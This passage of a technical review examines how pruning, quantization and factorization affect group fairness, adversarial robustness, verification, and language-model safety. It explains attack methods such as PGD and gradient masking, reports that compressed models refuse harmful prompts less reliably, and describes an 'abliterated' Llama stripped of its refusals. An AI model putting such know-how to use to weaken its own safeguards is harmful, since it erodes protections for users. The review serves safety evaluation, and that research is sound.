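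A group's gradient also grows with the model's errors on that group. With the usual classification loss, each example contributes to the gradient at most its error, |f(x) − y|, times the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights. The error is 0.01 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.40 if it gives a probability of 0.60. A group on which the original model already performs badly therefore tends to have a large gradient, even if it has as many examples as any other group.

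The curvature depends on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary. For a model with two classes, part of the bound on curvature is f(x) · (1 − f(x)), which is 0.25 when the model gives each class a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. This is the same idea as the margin in Dutta and colleagues' account of flips.

Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, by training a network to classify ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the data, and a mixed category called "Others" made up 7%. As pruning increased, accuracy for the white group stayed level and eventually rose. It fell sharply for "Others", which started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient. The theory explains why some groups are more vulnerable, but it would be poor at predicting the size of a loss because it relies on an approximation for small changes,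 and removing 90% of the weights is a large change.

### When pruning does not widen the gaps

*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used datasets in which all classes are the same size. Heavy pruning still widened the gaps in recall between classes, especially on harder tasks and in simpler networks, so unequal class sizes cannot be the only cause. Moderate pruning narrowed the gaps.

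Their measure is the difference between a class's accuracy and overall accuracy, divided by overall accuracy. In their example, one class's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and another's from 70% to 50%. The gap stays at 20 points, but by their measure it is a third wider because overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. Some of the widening they report under heavy pruning may have the same cause.

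Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) challenged the early results more directly in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. They trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA features together, for 100 passes through the data, and chose which weights to prune by ranking them across the whole network instead of pruning every layer equally. Accuracy rose from 90.4% in the unpruned models to 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

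Iofinova and colleagues mainly measured bias amplification. If 60% of the people wearing earrings in the test photographs are women, but women make up 65% of those the model labels as wearing earrings, the model has amplified the association by 0.05. They found no significant increase in this or their other bias measures at 90% to 95% sparsity. Beyond 95%, amplification rose for some features and groups, along with the share of predictions between 0.1 and 0.9, where the model is unsure. This fits Tran and colleagues' account, in which compression most affects the examples the model is unsure about.

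Hooker and colleagues therefore seem to have measured the effect of particular pruning methods as much as the effect of sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues attribute their models' better accuracy to the single ranking and the longer training. But a developer who prunes a model with little compute may still get results closer to those of Hooker and colleagues.

### Language models: common facts, rare facts and stereotypes

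Rare examples do not always lose the most accuracy when a model is compressed. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse when they tested language models on obscure and well-known facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One of their tests was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, which they divided into three equal groups by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject.

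Before compression, the models were always much more accurate on well-known subjects, so Wu and colleagues compared the share of its original accuracy that each group kept. Across 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the least-known group kept more than the overall average in 104, and the best-known group kept less in 92. With standard 4-bit quantization, all groups stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the average. When they pruned weights in regular patterns such as 2:4, the share kept for little-known facts was 23 to 40 points above the average.

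Guessing may partly explain why knowledge of obscure subjects appears to survive compression better than knowledge of famous ones. Suppose a model knows 40% of answers about famous subjects and 10% about obscure ones, and guesses another 5% correctly in each group. If compression erases half of the model's knowledge in each group but doesn't affect the guesses, accuracy falls from 45% to 25% for famous subjects and from 15% to 10% for obscure ones. The model therefore keeps 56% of its original accuracy on famous subjects and 67% on obscure ones.

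The pattern was also weaker on Head-to-Tail, a second set of 18,171 questions, where the best-known group kept less than average in only 49 of 105 cases. Another important difference from the image experiments is that Wu and colleagues did not retrain their pruned models. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, which kept adjusting the remaining weights to improve the average, probably in favour of common examples. The results from Wu and colleagues are good evidence against a general rule that compression erases rare knowledge first, but they do not contradict the findings on faces.

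Even with mild compression (4-bit GPTQ, 30% pruning by Wanda or the removal of 5% of the model's layers), 22% to 35% of the PopQA answers that had been right became wrong. Wu and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in these new errors, using the probabilities of the words in each answer. They rescaled these scores so that answers with a confidence of 0.5 are right about half the time.

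Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6. The original Llama model answered only 26% of the questions correctly, so its typical confidence on this scale must be lower than 0.4. An application that shows only answers with above-average confidence would therefore let many of the new errors through.

Compression shifted stereotyping in different directions for different groups. WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that doesn't. When Wu and colleagues quantized Llama to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant, the model's preference for the stereotypical sentence rose by about 6 points where the pronoun was male and fell by about 4 where it was female, so the overall change was close to zero. This matches what Hua and colleagues found with other tests.

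The largest shifts need more caution because Wu and colleagues picked them out from many subgroups, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Under 2:4 pruning, Llama's preference for the stereotype fell by 53 points on questions about secretaries (95% interval −78 to −14). A Qwen model's preference rose by 37.5 points on questions about Down's syndrome, but the interval (−17 to +74) includes zero.

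### Can compression reduce bias?

Some researchers have hoped that compression would make models fairer. *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* (Xu and Hu, 2022) describes how it could make them either fairer or less fair. A smaller model may forget toxic and biased text that a large model memorises, or it may rely more on crude associations because it lacks the capacity to learn exceptions.

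Researchers distilled GPT-2, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, into smaller models, called students, with 4 to 10 layers. The models continued thousands of prompts, and a classifier scored the results for toxicity. The smaller the student, the less toxic its text, including on prompts from Wikipedia comments that GPT-2 had not seen in training. Smaller students also chose the stereotypical sentence less often on WinoBias, but showed no clear trend on StereoSet, a broader test of stereotypes.

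The students wrote texts about half as long as GPT-2's, which gave them fewer chances to write something toxic. Length can't explain the differences among the students, because the 4-layer student wrote slightly more than the 10-layer one. Poor language ability might explain them, since perplexity worsened as the students got smaller, and a model that writes less coherently may also produce fewer recognisable insults. Xu and Hu acknowledge this problem. They also found no similar trend in DialoGPT, a family of chat models trained separately at each size, which suggests that small size alone does not reduce toxicity.

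The proposed explanation is regularization, which means anything that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Pruning with retraining can have this effect. The rise in accuracy that Iofinova and colleagues saw at high sparsity looks like an example, as does the narrowing of gaps that Good and colleagues saw under moderate pruning. But the details that a regularized model doesn't learn can include the features of people who are rare in the data, as well as insults it would otherwise have memorized. At 99% sparsity, average accuracy in Iofinova and colleagues' experiments was still higher than the original model's, but some bias scores had already worsened.

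The argument is weaker for post-training quantization, which gives the model no chance to learn a simpler solution. Bias scores sometimes improve, as they did for some moderately quantized models in Hong and colleagues' trust benchmark, but random shifts could explain this. Moderate pruning with enough retraining can probably leave bias unchanged or slightly lower. Xu and Hu do not prove the link between regularization and lower toxicity, so compression is not a reliable way to remove bias.

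### Remedies

Tran and colleagues tried to remove the cause that their analysis identified. Forcing every group to have the same gradient and curvature is slow, so they mainly required every group to have the same average loss, which tends to bring the other two closer together. In one experiment a small network classified ethnicity from UTKFace photographs, and they measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served age groups. These are the results when they applied the constraint to the pruned network:

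| Sparsity | Accuracy, ordinary pruning | Gap, ordinary pruning | Accuracy with equal losses | Gap with equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 17.9 points | 53.8% | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 18.6 points | 53.2% | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 15.2 points | 49.7% | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 13.4 points | 47.2% | 5.0 points |

At 90% sparsity, the remedy cut the accuracy gap between groups by more than half, but overall accuracy fell by almost 9 points. The best-served group must have lost at least 3.7 points, because its accuracy was at least 55.9% before and at most 52.2% afterwards. We can't tell from these averages whether the worst-served group gained anything. At 70% sparsity, the remedy widened the gap and lowered overall accuracy. Ordinary pruning also gave its smallest gap at the highest sparsity here, which does not fit the general claim that more pruning means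 more inequality.

Changing how the original network is trained may take less effort. Iofinova and colleagues found that unpruned networks trained to predict a single feature amplified gender associations much more than networks trained to predict all 40 together. The amplification was 0.15 compared with 0.04 for "oval face", and 0.11 compared with 0.03 for "big nose". They also used the original model to identify the people for whom pruning is most likely to change the prediction, so that a developer can override the pruned model in those cases.

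Good and colleagues instead changed how pruning selects weights to remove. Many methods pick the weights whose removal would change the training objective least, but that objective usually includes a penalty on large weights, which distorts the ranking. Their method subtracts the penalty before ranking the weights, and it widened the accuracy gaps between classes less than the other methods they tested.

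Disputed images can also help developers check a compressed model, especially when the dataset doesn't record people's age or sex. At 90% sparsity, 3,229 of roughly 20,000 CelebA test images were disputed, few enough for people to look through. But finding them took 30 original and 30 pruned models. A developer with one of each can only list the images on which the two differ, and many of those differences will be due to chance.

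## Adversarial examples against pruned and quantized classifiers

The accuracy losses described so far are accidental, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. A compressed classifier can therefore match the original on ordinary photographs and still be easier to fool. Some researchers have found this, while others have found compressed models harder to fool. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strong their attacks were.

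### The attack and the usual defence

For an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for the disturbance δ that raises the model's loss L the most within the limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works in small steps. At each step the attacker computes, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection then pulls any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit:

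x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) )

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, ε is 8, α is 2, and brightening the pixel always raises the loss. The pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

PGD can miss the worst-case perturbation, so robust accuracy measured with it is only an upper bound on the true value. Many researchers therefore prefer AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness.

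The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training problem:

minimise over θ: Σ_i max L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), with the maximum over all δ within the limit ε

For each training image, PGD searches for a perturbation that increases the model's loss. A training step then adjusts the weights θ toward classifying the perturbed image correctly. With ten PGD steps, training needs about eleven gradient computations per image instead of one.

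Classifiers without this defence have almost no robustness to strong attacks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. Accuracy that low has little room to fall further, so it is hard to tell whether compression has made a model less robust.

### Why pruning studies disagree

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews the early experiments. Wang and colleagues (2018) found that pruned networks were less robust to FGSM attacks than the originals, while PGD defeated both. Guo and colleagues (2018) found that moderately sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, up to a threshold of sparsity, and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found that removing filters or layers improved robustness. The latter two studies did not test PGD, and both retrained their networks after pruning,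 which may have improved robustness as much as the pruning did.

Retraining may also explain a puzzling result from Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*. They pruned five ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, and retrained them on photographs of office objects without adversarial training. The table gives average accuracy under seven attacks at their stronger setting, for pruned networks that lost about half of their weights:

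| Network | Weights removed | Original | Pruned | Initial learning rate in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 22.3% | 35.4% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-34 | 47% | 26.5% | 49.1% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-101 | 45% | 30.3% | 53.9% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 0.0001 |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 32.9% | 22.5% | 0.0001 |

Shen and colleagues trained all the original networks at a learning rate of 0.0001. The three pruned networks that they retrained at a higher rate became more robust, and the two that they retrained at 0.0001 became less robust. The learning rate fits these results better than the amount of pruning does, but five networks are too few to be conclusive, and ResNet-50 did gain robustness when it lost only 10% of its weights. Much heavier pruning hurt at any learning rate. For example, ResNet-101 averaged 9.4% with 89% of its weights removed.

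Even the stronger setting was mild, with a PGD limit of about 1 per pixel instead of the usual 8.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% sparsity beat dense ones under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength, and attributes this to a smoother loss with fewer directions to exploit. This advantage may not extend to AutoAttack. For classifiers without adversarial training, the evidence as of 2026 suggests that moderate pruning with retraining can make weak attacks less effective and that heavy pruning makes them more effective. None of these studies shows that pruning alone protects a model from a strong attack.

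### Rounding and gradient masking

Quantization can look like a much better defence than it is. PGD depends on the gradient, but a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. If a network rounds an internal value of 2.30 to 2, it also rounds 2.31 to 2, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Inputs that fool the network still exist, but the attack can't find them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this effect, called gradient masking, gives a false sense of security.

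Shen and colleagues' tests of 8-bit networks show how large the illusion of robustness can be. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. At its stronger setting, it cut the original ResNet-18's accuracy from 88.61% to 0.00%, but the 8-bit copy's only from 88.26% to 87.90%. The 8-bit ResNet-50 scored slightly higher under this attack than on clean images, which shows that the attack was not working, and the quantization software could not compute gradients.

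Shen and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking. They also tried an attack that adds black and white dots and needs no gradients. At the attack's stronger setting, the 8-bit versions did better than the originals for two networks and worse for three. For example, ResNet-50 rose from 42.4% to 58.0%, while ResNet-152 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices also resisted some gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs. But such attacks often estimate a slope from small changes in the model's confidence, and rounding can hide those changes too.

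A good test for gradient masking is to compute the attack on the full-precision model, where the gradients work, and then apply it to the quantized one. If masking is the only protection, this transferred attack will do far more damage than a direct one. *AERIAL* (2026) ran this test on networks that classify brain recordings. The 8-bit version had a robust accuracy of 22.57% under direct attacks and 22.78% under transferred ones, compared with 22.83% for the full-precision network. Quantization therefore had little effect on robustness, and there was no sign of masking.

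The direct attacks worked because the researchers simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in a way that kept useful gradients. Robust accuracy was 27.58% in the simulation and 27.78% in a separate test on a real device, so the simulation was a fair substitute.

### Small disturbances vanish and larger ones grow

Rounding can also give some real protection if the network rounds its activations as well as its weights. Suppose it rounds activations to whole numbers. A disturbance of 0.1 changes an activation from 2.3 to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, so the disturbance vanishes. A disturbance of 0.3 changes it to 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the next layer receives a change of 1, more than three times the original disturbance.

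Rounding leaves the average size of a disturbance unchanged. If activations lie at random positions between whole numbers, a shift of 0.1 crosses a rounding boundary one time in ten and then becomes a shift of 1, so the average change is still 0.1. An attacker can exploit this by targeting activations that are close to a boundary.

Later layers may then enlarge the change. If each of ten layers multiplies it by 1.3, it becomes almost 14 times as large, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about a third. A network's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on this overall growth. Lin and colleagues (2019), whose work Pavlitska and colleagues review, found that ordinary quantization helped against small disturbances but hurt against large ones. When they added a training penalty to keep the growth low, their quantized networks became more robust than the full-precision versions.

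*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found the same pattern with several attacks, including AutoAttack. At small ε, 2-bit and 4-bit models were more accurate than 32-bit ones, but their accuracy fell more steeply as ε grew. A test at a single ε can therefore make quantization appear to either help or hurt robustness, depending on the value chosen.

Pruning and low-rank factorization have a related problem. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. A weight matrix stretches inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. For a layer of width h in which k singular values dominate, they prove that

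‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − b) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input, and ‖W‖_F is the overall size of the weights. The remainder r is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the top k, and b measures how unequal the top k are. If ‖W‖_F is fixed, a smaller k allows a larger ‖W‖₂.

For example, a matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an overall size of 2, as does one with 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36. The second matrix is much easier to approximate with a single direction, but it nearly doubles any disturbance along that direction. Compressing the matrix by removing the three small values leaves the 1.9 unchanged. So the weakness comes from training a network to be compressible, and the network has it even before it is compressed. Barsbey and colleagues found that the weakness persisted under adversarial training.

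### Why robust networks are harder to compress

An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for every image in a box extending ε in each direction around the training image. A straight boundary that separates two points may still cut through the corners of the boxes around them, so the robust boundary has to bend more, and the network needs more capacity to represent it.

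This also explains why robustness tends to fall before accuracy does. Compression can move the decision boundary close enough to a clean image for an attack to succeed, while the image itself stays on the correct side. Pavlitska and colleagues found this order fairly consistently across studies once compression passed a critical level.

### HYDRA: learning which weights to prune

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size, whether or not they matter for robustness. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead chose the weights to keep by solving

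minimise over m: average of L_adv(θ ⊙ m, x, y), where m has at most k ones and otherwise zeros

The mask m switches each weight in θ on or off, and L_adv is the loss on attacked images. There are too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight a score. The network runs with only the k highest-scoring weights, but training updates all the scores, so a weight that was switched off can be switched on again. The scores start in proportion to the original weights, since random starting scores worked much worse. Once the mask is final, adversarial training adjusts the remaining weights.

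The table gives clean and robust accuracy for VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Before pruning, the adversarially trained network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under a PGD attack with ε = 8.

| Sparsity | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA | Small network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
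| 95% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Pruning 90% of the weights with HYDRA reduced robust accuracy by 2.4 points. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA did much better than magnitude pruning, but the network still lost 11% of its original clean accuracy and 20% of its original robust accuracy, which fits the idea that robustness needs more capacity. The small networks did worst, so it is better to train a large robust network and then prune it.

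These results are more credible than most because Sehwag and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They ran PGD with up to 1,000 steps and 100 restarts, as well as a set of attacks including gradient-free ones, and the pruned networks followed the same trend as the unpruned ones. *S2AP* (2025), which presents a later score-based pruning method, reports further gains in both robust and clean accuracy.

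### Joint training and fine-tuning after compression

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combined pruning, factorization and quantization in a single training problem. They wrote each weight matrix as

W = UV + C

and minimised the adversarial loss under two limits. U, V and C could contain only k nonzero numbers in total across the network, and the nonzero numbers in each matrix could take at most 2^b different values. The product UV provides the low-rank structure, C corrects individual weights, and b sets the number of bits. Training alternates between reducing the adversarial loss and moving the weights towards values that satisfy the limits.

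On CIFAR-10, an uncompressed ResNet-34 with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 93.67%. With 0.5% of the weights left and ε = 8, joint training reached 75.69% on clean images and 48.75% under PGD. Pruning an adversarially trained network and then fine-tuning it gave 72.96% and 45.69%, about 3 points lower on each measure. Adding 8-bit quantization to joint training, which shrinks the model by another factor of four, gave 74.86% and 48.10%.

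Gui and colleagues describe the joint method's results as comparable to those of the uncompressed adversarially trained network, but they show that network's results only as a line on a graph, at ε = 4. Their PGD attack used only 7 steps, while HYDRA's main tests used 50 steps and 10 restarts, so a stronger attack might lower the robust accuracies that Gui and colleagues report.

A simpler approach is to compress first and then run adversarial training for a short time. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tried this with three passes through the data. These are their clean and robust accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

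| Original's training and compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pruned | 86.7% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 0.0% | 82.0% / 57.0% |
| Ordinary, 8-bit | 88.2% / 0.1% | 90.8% / 0.0% | 84.2% / 60.0% |
| Adversarial, pruned | 75.0% / 35.3% | 89.3% / 3.3% | 83.2% / 57.1% |
| Adversarial, 8-bit | 85.6% / 58.1% | 90.8% / 4.0% | 84.3% / 57.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, the standard way to recover accuracy after pruning, removed nearly all the robustness of the adversarially trained networks. The 8-bit network's robust accuracy fell from 58% to 4% while its clean accuracy rose by 5 points, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved.

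The gains from adversarial fine-tuning are less certain. These small experiments apparently used PGD alone. In one of them, an 8-bit network classifying pictures of clothing had 84.93% accuracy both with and without the attack, which is either a misprint or the result of a failed attack. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested their larger networks with AutoAttack, and an 8-bit Wide ResNet with adversarial fine-tuning scored only 11.25% on the same clothing pictures.

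On CIFAR-10, an 8-bit Wide ResNet with adversarial fine-tuning had 20.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.99% for an uncompressed one with full adversarial training. Fine-tuning matched full training in about 10 minutes instead of 118, but the fully trained model was not very robust itself.

### Attacks made on the original

An attacker often has the original model, because developers publish it, but not the compressed copy inside a product. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping the copy secret protects it. They made adversarial images using uncompressed image classifiers, then tested the same images on versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. Images made with the PGD attack on a ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.1% to 7.8%. Five pruned copies scored between 7.1%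 and 8.3% on the same images, so keeping them secret would have given almost no protection.

Vora and colleagues' experiment cannot establish their conclusion that compression "does not undermine adversarial robustness". It tests the compressed copies only against attacks designed for a different model, and an attack designed for each copy could do more damage. The originals also scored below 10% already, so the copies had little room to do worse.

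Attacks transfer between models of different precision. In *AERIAL*, they transferred almost equally well from full-precision to 8-bit models and from 8-bit to full-precision models. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* found that adversarial patches designed on a 32-bit model remained effective on 8-, 4- and 2-bit models. These patches change one small area of the picture freely instead of changing every pixel slightly. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* claims that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against dense ones, but *AERIAL*'s nearly equal results do not support that for 8-bit models.

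### What formal verification can prove

Attacks can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that it is safe. Formal verification tries to prove that no change to the input within a set limit alters the model's answer. Researchers often assume exact arithmetic in these proofs, but real chips round numbers, so a proof about the exact network does not automatically hold for a rounded copy.

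A robustness proof for the original model can also hold for its quantized version if the margin is large enough. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class outscores every other class by at least 0.2 under all allowed perturbations. If quantization provably changes the difference between any two scores by at most 0.1 on those inputs, the quantized model also classifies them correctly. If the guaranteed lead is only 0.05, the quantized model needs its own proof.

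Verifying a quantized network can take a very long time. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is a class that probably includes much harder problems than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) attribute the extra difficulty to the richer language that the 2020 paper allowed for stating the property to be proved. This corrects the conclusion many readers drew from the 2020 result, that quantization makes verification harder.

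Alsmann and colleagues show that verification is NP-complete for a network with a fixed number of bits, as it is for exact arithmetic. A counterexample is an input with a limited number of bits, and a computer can check it quickly by running the network. With known methods, finding a counterexample or proving that none exists can still take time exponential in the size of the network.

Practical tools have improved within these limits. The 2020 paper's method was several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) translates the quantized network into equations and inequalities over whole numbers. Their basic method never certifies an unsafe network and, given enough time, always reaches an answer. To save time, they first use gradients to search for a counterexample and calculate bounds on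 each neuron's value, which can settle some cases without the full search.

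## Refusals, bias and other safety behaviour of language models after compression

Formal verification requires a property expressed as inequalities between numbers, and nobody has expressed "refuses harmful requests" that way. The evidence about language models therefore comes from running the original and compressed models on the same prompts and scoring their responses.

Hong and colleagues made an early and broad comparison of this kind in 2024. They took three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-2 Chat, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. They quantized the models with GPTQ or AWQ. They also pruned half of the weights in the 2:4 pattern with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT or Wanda, without retraining. Then they scored every model from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions. Five were stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. The other three were robustness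 to deliberately altered text, to unfamiliar styles of input, and to misleading examples in the prompt. They measured general ability with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

With 8-bit quantization, no score fell by as much as 3 points. With 4-bit quantization, which was tested mainly on Llama-2 Chat, no score fell by more than 5 points. Pruning saves about as much memory as 8-bit quantization, but it lowered each model's scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions.

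At 3 bits, the MMLU score was no longer a useful warning of losses in safety and robustness. Llama-2 Chat lost about 3 points on MMLU under AWQ, but about 10 on fairness. Under GPTQ it lost about 8 points on MMLU, 30 on unfamiliar input and 50 on toxicity. The 3-bit GPTQ copy responded to about 80% of the toxicity prompts despite instructions to avoid toxic content, compared with between 10% and 60% for the original and higher-precision copies.

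Some of this damage is less worrying than it looks. On the tests with unfamiliar input, the 3-bit GPTQ model often wrote "pos" where the instructions required "positive", or wrote nothing, and the scorer counted both as wrong. Hong and colleagues suspect that the model had lost much of its ability to follow instructions, and a separate test of that ability supported this. Losing that ability would also explain the toxicity result, since the model was instructed to avoid toxic content.

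### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

Quantization also raised some scores. Llama-2 Chat's ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with 4-bit AWQ. In this test, the model must judge whether an action is immoral, and some prompts include a sentence meant to mislead it. The 4-bit GPTQ model was misled less often and declined to answer less often than the unquantized model. The gain disappeared at 3 bits.

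Hong and colleagues regard such gains as nearly free improvements in trustworthiness. But a change of 22 points in either direction is strong evidence that the derived model no longer behaves like the original. Their criterion for preserving a property allows a drop of up to 5 points and any rise, so a model can change a great deal and still pass.

The fairness gains need even more careful interpretation. In that test, the model reads a census record and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure, the equalized odds difference, is the larger of two gaps between men and women in the rate of "yes" predictions, one among people who do earn that much and one among people who don't. The scorer counts a refusal as "no", so a model that refuses every question has a gap of zero and looks perfectly fair. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2 Chat had a smaller gap than the original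 because it refused more than half of the questions. The 4-bit copy also became fairer, but without refusing more than the original did.

The random choice of calibration text also affects the safety of the compressed model. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small calibration set, 128 samples in these experiments, and Hong and colleagues repeated the 3- and 4-bit runs with three random sets. With 4-bit GPTQ, the scores for fairness, ethics and misleading examples varied by more than 5 points between sets. At 3 bits the variation reached 15 points, and it did not show up in the MMLU scores. Compressing the same model twice with the same method and settings can therefore produce models whose scores differ by more than the 5-point tolerance.

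### No single 4-bit method is safest

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on open-ended questions. They started from XSafety, an existing set of safety questions. For each question, GPT-4o estimated ten times how likely a model would be to decline it on ethical grounds. They kept the questions with an average above 50%, removed poor ones by hand, and called the remaining 1,067 questions OpenSafetyMini.

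Two of the methods, AWQ and QUIK, round weights to evenly spaced values, and QUIK leaves the most important ones unrounded. The other two, QUIP# and AQLM, use vector quantization, which replaces a whole group of weights at once with the closest entry in a stored list of patterns. This wastes less precision when there are very few bits to spend. The table gives the share of answers on OpenSafetyMini that an automatic judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, rated safe:

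| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. The number of bits also predicted safety poorly, since Llama was safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QUIP#. With 1,067 questions, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gaps between QUIK and AWQ. But the table has only one compressed copy per setting, and the variation between calibration sets that Hong and colleagues measured could change the order of some methods.

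Five linguists also rated the answers of four Llama versions, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. The linguists had a separate category for garbled text, which made a difference at 2 bits. The judge rated 84.3% of the 2-bit QUIP# answers safe, while the linguists rated 78.8% safe, 13.5% unsafe and 6.3% garbled. They had rated 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe and 0.7% garbled.

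One of the four versions was an "abliterated" Llama, modified to remove its ability to refuse. Only 63.3% of its answers on OpenSafetyMini were safe, but it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the same as the original model. A model can recognise the safe option in a list and still write a harmful answer when asked. Multiple-choice safety scores are therefore very weak evidence that a compressed model still refuses.

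### Low-rank factorization

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (*Decomposed Trust*, 2025) extended the trust tests to low-rank factorization. They compressed the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to half its size with three methods. Plain singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most. FWSVD gives more weight to parameters that matter for the task, and BASEL chooses directions by what they contribute to the meaning of the output.

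Compression reduced leaks of memorised training data but mostly increased leaks of personal details given in the conversation. To test memorisation, the researchers gave the models up to 200 tokens of the text preceding an address in the Enron emails, a large public collection of office correspondence, and checked whether the models completed the address. All the compressed models did so less often than the original, as one would expect if factorization discards rarely used details. The other test put a person's phone number or social security number into the conversation and then asked for it. The compressed models leaked more than the original when the prompt contained no examples or contained examples of a model declining. When the examples showed a model giving such details away, the compressed models leaked slightly less, by 0.9% to 4.1%, presumably because they also copied the examples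 less faithfully.

Asante and colleagues attribute the extra leaks to damaged safety mechanisms. That explanation fits poorly here because the model was the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. A general decline in the model's ability to recognise what a prompt calls for would explain both results.

Their finding that factorization mostly improves adversarial robustness depends on how they measured it. They compared how far each model's accuracy dropped from clean text to attacked text, and treated a smaller drop as greater robustness. Suppose the original model scores 85% on clean text and 45% on attacked text, a drop of 40 points, and the compressed model scores 65% and 40%, a drop of 25 points. The compressed model is more robust by this measure, although it is less accurate on both kinds of text. Robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked text, would rank the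 original higher.

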